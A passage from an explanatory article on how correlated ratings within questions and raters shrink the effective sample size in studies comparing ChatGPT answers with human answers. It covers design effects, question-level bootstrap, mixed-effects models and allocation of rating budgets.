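where $m$ is the number of judgments per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgments of the same question. Kabir and colleagues at Virginia Tech collected 300 ratings on 32 questions, or about 9.4 per question. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, these carry as much information as about 112 independent ratings. The margin of error around ChatGPT's win rate of 68% grows from about 5 percentage points to 9.

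The real loss was probably greater, because the ratings were spread unevenly across questions. Most questions had five to fifteen raters, but three had all 30. Accounting for this reduces the effective number of judgments to about 78 and raises the margin of error to about 10 points. ChatGPT's true win rate on similar questions could then be anywhere from 58% to 78%, so it would still be ahead.

The Purdue result is less certain. Its 56 comparisons covered eight questions, with seven comparisons each. If the comparisons were independent, ChatGPT's plausible win rate would be 22% to 47%, entirely below half. With the same assumed correlation, they provide about as much information as 25 independent ones, and the range widens to roughly 16% to 53%. The human answers were probably better, but an even split on other questions is still possible. The difference between the two universities' results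 is still too large to attribute to chance.

The correlation within questions may even be higher than 0.2. When raters simply choose between two answers, it is nearly the same as kappa for several raters, and the experts in Xu, Song and colleagues' study had kappas of 0.40 to 0.65. At a correlation of 0.5, the 300 Virginia Tech ratings would give only about as much information as 58 independent ratings, even if they were spread equally across the questions. High agreement is a good sign about the raters, but it means that each extra rater on the same question adds less information.

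Judgments by the same rater can also be correlated. Only five people judged the 195 pairs in the study by Ayers and colleagues. The published range for ChatGPT's win rate, 75.0% to 81.8%, is what 585 independent judgments would give. Allowing for correlation among the three judgments on each question would widen it only slightly. But if each person made 117 judgments, a correlation of 0.05 between judgments by the same rater would reduce the effective number to about 86 and widen the range to roughly 70% to 87%. ChatGPT would still be far ahead, but a smaller lead might no longer be distinguishable from a tie.

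This mistake is common. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review from July 2026, found that several studies had treated repeated ratings from the same participant or question as independent. But clustering doesn't always matter. Lee found almost no clustering by question on Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own questions and the same pair of models rarely gets the same question twice.

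The simplest remedy is to calculate a win rate for each question and analyse those figures, so that 32 questions supply 32 data points. Another is to resample whole questions, a version of the bootstrap method. A computer draws 32 questions at random from the original 32, allowing repeats, and keeps all the ratings for each one. It calculates the win rate, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results show how much the win rate might change with a different set of questions.

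A mixed-effects model can allow for questions and raters together. If $P_{ij}$ is the chance that rater $j$ prefers the model answer to question $i$, then

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = \mu + q_i + r_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the general preference for model answers, $q_i$ is how much question $i$ favours the model, and $r_j$ is how much rater $j$ does. The software estimates how widely the $q$ and $r$ values vary and includes that variation in the uncertainty about $\mu$. Neither this method nor the bootstrap works well with very few raters or questions. Five raters are too few to estimate how much raters in general differ, and eight questions are a poor sample of everything programmers ask.

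It is better to avoid the problem when planning the study. The table shows four ways to allocate 300 judgments, again with a correlation of 0.2 within questions and a win rate of 68%. The figures are not adjusted for clustering by rater.

| Questions | Raters per question | Effective number of judgments | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 5 points |
| 100 | 3 | 214 | 6 points |
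| 30 | 10 | 107 | 9 points |
| 10 | 30 | 44 | 14 points |

With a single question, the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 5 here, however many people take part. *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, a survey published in August 2026, had enough participants to detect very small differences. But they all judged one case with one human reply, and the researchers acknowledge that the results can't be generalised to other cases.

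Using one rater per question gives the most precise win rate but no way to measure agreement. Two or three raters are usually a good compromise, because they show how often people disagree and leave most of the budget for new questions.
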